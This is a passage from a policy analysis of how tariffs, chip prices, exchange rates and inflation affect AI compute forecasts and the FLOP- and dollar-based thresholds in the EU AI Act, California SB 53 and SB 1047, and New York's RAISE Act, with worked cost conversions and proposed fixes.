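Even at a low probability, this risk is as important as a likely tariff. If the chance of a four-year interruption were 1 percent a year, the average delay over a four-year forecast would be about 1.9 months, compared with 1.5 months for a 50 percent chance of a tariff that cuts US capacity by 20 percent. The 1 percent is only an assumption, and the 1.9-month estimate changes in proportion to it.

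The main argument against including a blockade in an ordinary forecast is that nobody can estimate its probability from past blockades of chip factories. Taking two months off the central forecast to account for the risk would also be misleading, because the most likely outcome is no interruption and the alternative is a delay of years. Epoch AI states that its count of future models does not account for global conflicts or natural disasters, which is defensible if readers notice the exclusion.

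Readers may mistake an 80 or 90 percent interval for the full range of what could happen, but the intervals in these compute forecasts come mostly from uncertainty about growth rates, spending and how companies divide their compute. A reader who wants to know how bad things could get needs a separate scenario that includes an interruption in chip supply. This matters most to anyone whose plans would fail without new chips, such as a company that has borrowed against future computing sales.

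An export ban needs different treatment because it mostly moves chips from one country to another. When the United States blocks a sale to China, Nvidia can often use the memory and packaging for another customer, so the world's total compute changes little, though China's may change a lot. Export controls therefore belong in any forecast of China's compute, and Dean includes them in his.

A ban on chipmaking machines would reduce world compute more if it affected the countries that make most of the chips. If it cut yearly growth in world compute from 2.5-fold to twofold, a tenfold increase would take 3.3 years instead of 2.5. That delay of almost ten months would keep growing for as long as the ban lasted.

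## Do prices and currencies affect legal thresholds for AI?

Lawmakers use thresholds to decide which AI models and companies must follow extra safety rules. Some thresholds are set in training compute, measured in FLOP, and others in money, such as training cost, company revenue or research spending. Tariffs and exchange rates can change which models exceed a training-cost threshold. This matters little today, because California's governor vetoed the best-known bill with such a threshold and New York has dropped its own.

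### Thresholds in FLOP and in dollars

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the threshold unchanged. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

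California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

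New York's RAISE Act originally used training cost to help determine which models and developers it covered. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one such model and more than $100 million in total. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one. The cost threshold for those models was $5 million in the version of the bill quoted in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

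When Hochul signed the bill, she wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replace the cost tests with California's revenue test. The amended text from the New York State Senate keeps the 10²⁶ figure.

Other proposals would choose which companies to regulate based on how much they spend on research. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending.

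| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Money threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million revenue, for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million training cost, or $5 million for distilled models | Replaced |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million revenue, for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
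| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million training cost | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Anthropic's proposal | None | About $100 million revenue or $1 billion research or capital spending | Proposal only |

### How SB 1047 priced a training run

SB 1047 covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) based that cost on the average price of cloud compute when training began. A company that owned its chips would also have had to use this price, even if its own costs were lower. A tariff that began halfway through a training run would not have changed the model's status, because the price was fixed on the first day.

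From January 2026, the state would have adjusted the $100 million threshold every year in line with California's consumer price index, rounding to the nearest $100. A 3 percent rise in consumer prices would have raised the threshold to $103 million. The law blog Inside Global Tech noted that a state agency could have chosen a new FLOP figure from 2027 but could not have changed the dollar amount.

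A model made by fine-tuning a covered model had its own pair of thresholds, 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

### An illustrative conversion

The cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips work and what they cost to rent:

**training cost = FLOP ÷ useful FLOP per accelerator-hour × price per accelerator-hour**

Suppose an accelerator rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of an Nvidia H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. It performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so each dollar buys 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Now suppose rental prices rise by 15.6 percent, CCIA's estimate of how much a wider chip tariff would add to the cost of a data center.

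| | At $2.00 an hour | At $2.31 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP that $100 million buys | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP | $13.9 million | $16.1 million |
| Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | $139 million | $161 million |

A law with only a $100 million threshold would become stricter, because it would start to cover training runs of between 6.2 × 10²⁵ and 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although those models would be no more capable than before. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would still cover the same models, but fewer companies could afford to train one. For example, a company with $150 million could reach it at the old price but not at the new one.

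SB 1047 required a model to meet both tests. In this example, a run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP costs more than $100 million at either price, so the tariff would not change which models are covered. The dollar test would affect coverage only if the rental price fell below $1.44 an hour.

But with newer chips, the price increase could change whether the law covers a model. A B200 working at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The lowest bid for one in India's fourth public tender was 290.70 rupees an hour, or $3.13 at the December 2026 exchange rate. At that price, a training run slightly above 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $96 million, and the law would not cover the model. If prices were 15.6 percent higher, the run would cost about $112 million and the law would apply.

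The dollar test would also have limited what the state agency could do. Suppose the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP because smaller models had become dangerous. At $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs $69 million, too little to meet the dollar test, so the law would still not have covered any model below 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

New York's original rule for distilled models was more sensitive to prices because it set no minimum number of FLOP for the distillation itself. At $2 an hour, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 15.6 percent price increase lowers that to 3.1 × 10²⁴, so the law would also cover models whose distillation used an amount of compute between the two figures.

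### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Technical progress affects both kinds of threshold much more than a tariff would. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, and its 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

| Change | FLOP that $100 million buys | Ability of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP |
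|---|---|---|
| Compute prices rise 15.6% | Down 13.5% | No change |
| Rental prices rise 30%, as in early 2026 | Down 23% | No change |
| One year of better chips | Up 49% | No change |
| One year of better algorithms | No change | As if trained with 2.8 times the compute |

After four years at these rates, $100 million buys about five times as much compute, and each FLOP achieves as much as 64 did at the start. A model just under a fixed FLOP threshold would then be as capable as one trained today with 64 times as much compute. A model just under a fixed money threshold would be as capable as one trained today with more than 300 times the compute that the same money now buys.

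A change in training method can also have a larger effect than a tariff. An H100 can perform twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If a developer could do the whole run in 8-bit at the same 40 percent of top speed, 10²⁶ operations would cost $69 million instead of $139 million. The model would then fall below SB 1047's dollar threshold, but every operation would still count toward SB 53's.

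Whether a legislature should raise or lower a FLOP threshold in response to these changes depends on its aim. A threshold meant to cover every model above a certain level of ability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise, because the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the Act's threshold when necessary and mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper hardware brings more developers above it and is usually a reason to raise it.

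In Europe, the pressure so far has been to raise the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies. In November 2025 CCIA, the trade association behind the 15.6 percent estimate, complained that the Commission's proposed amendments had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although it expected the rules to become enforceable in August and tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵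 FLOP within months.

A low FLOP threshold can cover fairly cheap models. The Indian developer Sarvam AI reportedly received nearly 18 million H100-hours through its government's program, at a full price of about $29 million. At the speed assumed above, that is enough for 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Sarvam used all of it to train one general-purpose model and offered the model in Europe, the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act. The same model would be well below the thresholds in California and New York.

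### Exchange rates and inflation

A currency can affect a dollar threshold by changing the price of chips or the dollar value of foreign costs. The effect through chip prices is tiny for the Taiwan dollar. If the currency rose 10 percent, $100 million would still buy about 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Currency conversion can matter more. SB 1047's definition gave no exchange rate and did not specify which country's cloud prices to average. At Sarvam's price of about 139 rupees per H100-hour, and again assuming each H100 runs at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about 9.65 billion rupees.

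| Date | Rupees per dollar | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 86.3 | $112 million |
| May 2026 | 96.9 | $99.6 million |
| December 2026 | 92.98 | $104 million |

If California had accepted Indian prices, a run slightly larger than 10²⁶ FLOP could have been exempt from the law in May but covered in December, even though its cost in rupees had not changed. This problem does not arise if the law requires US cloud prices, or if the developer rents from a provider that charges in dollars.

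The revenue test in SB 53's definition of a large developer doesn't specify an exchange rate either. A Korean company with revenue of 730 billion won would be over the $500 million threshold at the end-of-2025 rate of 1,440 won per dollar but under it at the March 2026 rate of 1,523.5. Using the average rate for the year in which the company earned the money would be sensible, since it's closest to how companies normally report foreign revenue.

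None of this makes any difference to the leading labs. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in $500 million in less than three days.

Inflation lowers the real value of a revenue threshold fixed in dollars. SB 53's $500 million threshold has no yearly adjustment, so after ten years of 3 percent inflation it would be worth about $372 million in today's money. The law would then cover smaller companies than the legislature intended.

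A consumer price index is a reasonable way to adjust a revenue threshold, but it works badly for a threshold based on training costs. It tracks prices like rent and food, which usually rise while the price of computing falls. If chips improved by 49 percent in a year and consumer prices rose by 3 percent, SB 1047's threshold would rise to $103 million, enough to buy 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold would have to fall to $67 million to stay equivalent to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

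### Who chooses the price

SB 1047 left the cost estimate to the developer, but required it to be reasonable. Cloud compute has many prices. In the first round of India's program, the lowest price for an H100 was 31 percent higher on demand than with a one-year reservation, a gap twice the size of the tariff increase in the example. A developer could also choose between prices for older and newer chips. The same number of FLOP costs $139 million in the H100 example above and $96 million in the B200 example.

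A developer that wanted to avoid the law would choose the lowest price it could defend. To challenge that price, an official would need to know which chips the developer used, when training started and what similar customers were paying that day.

A company has even more choice over how much research spending it reports, because it decides how quickly to write off its chips. The 100-day run in the earlier example used up $304 million of the chips' value if they lasted five years and $507 million if they lasted three. A company just above a spending threshold could fall below it by assuming its chips would last longer. A law could limit this by specifying a lifetime for chips, or by counting what the company paid for equipment that year.

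The EU's test can also depend on prices, because the act allows the Commission to estimate a model's training compute from the cost, duration or energy use of training. Training compute is one of several criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. If a developer reportedly spent $14 million, a price of $2 an hour implies about 10²⁵ FLOP, while $2.31 implies 8.7 × 10²⁴. An official who used an outdated price could therefore put the model on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The mistake would matter less than under a strict cost test, because the Commission also considers the model's abilities and number of users.

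### The case for each unit

SB 53 lists criteria that are useful for comparing thresholds. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a rule will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the result.

FLOP does well on the first of these, because a developer plans the size of a training run before starting it. Outsiders can roughly estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Some discretion remains over what to count. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention the compute used to generate training data, which Dean guesses took a fifth of the leading lab's compute in 2024. The larger weakness is that FLOP becomes a less reliable guide to a model's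 abilities every year.

A cost test protects universities and small companies from rules written for large ones. The argument for it is stronger when it is combined with a FLOP threshold, since a FLOP threshold alone will cover cheaper and cheaper models as chips improve. But a cost test is harder to verify than a FLOP threshold, because an outsider has to know both the FLOP and the price. It can also exempt a powerful model because its developer trained it cheaply. The LessWrong post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* criticized an earlier draft of the bill for requiring both tests instead of either one.

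Most companies can easily measure their revenue, and a developer knows its previous year's figure before it starts training. Revenue is also a good test of who can afford heavier duties. The rule on affiliates stops a large corporation from avoiding those duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a new lab with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would be exempt, however powerful its model. A research-spending test would cover that lab, but it would have the accounting problems described above.

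Some possible criteria don't depend on FLOP or money. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a paper on the website of the law firm Cravath, lists performance on benchmarks, number of users, how people use a model and number of parameters.

### Possible repairs

A legislature could index a cost threshold to the price of computing instead of consumer prices. The dollar figure would then rise after a tariff and fall as chips improved. But if the figure is always adjusted to match the cost of 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would be simpler to set the threshold in FLOP.

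A fixed reference price is more useful. An agency could publish one price per unit of compute each January, in dollars, and require every developer to use it for runs that start that year. The calculation would then not depend on the choice of chip, contract or exchange rate, and a developer could work out in advance whether a run would cross the threshold. A new tariff would affect the threshold at the next update. If the agency never updated the price, the cost test would become a FLOP threshold.

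Averaging prices over several years would soften sudden changes, but it causes a larger error when prices have a strong trend. With a three-year average, a 15.6 percent increase raises the reference price by only about 5 percent in the first year. But if the price of a given amount of compute had fallen by a third each year, from $4.44 to $2.98 to $2, the average would be $3.14, 57 percent above the current price, and the $100 million threshold would cover runs as small as 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Averaging is better suited to exchange rates, which have no trend as strong.

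Requiring both FLOP and training cost protects small developers from a FLOP threshold that has become too low. But a model is exempt if it falls below either threshold, so an outdated cost threshold can exempt models that an updated FLOP threshold was meant to cover. Covering models that meet either test would prevent this but bring in more small developers. SB 53's combination seems better than either approach, because FLOP determines which models the law covers and revenue affects only how much their developers have to do. A tariff cannot change the FLOP in a training run, and it can change a developer's revenue only through the developer's own prices and sales.

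A law could also tie the threshold to the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. They expect a threshold covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date to capture only 14 to 16 new models a year. Prices would affect such a threshold only by changing the size of the largest run. But a developer might not know in advance whether its model would qualify, because a competitor could finish a larger run first. Regulators could give developers a year of certainty by fixing the threshold each January at a tenth of the largest run known by then. They would need a reliable figure for that run, though, and labs often keep such figures secret.
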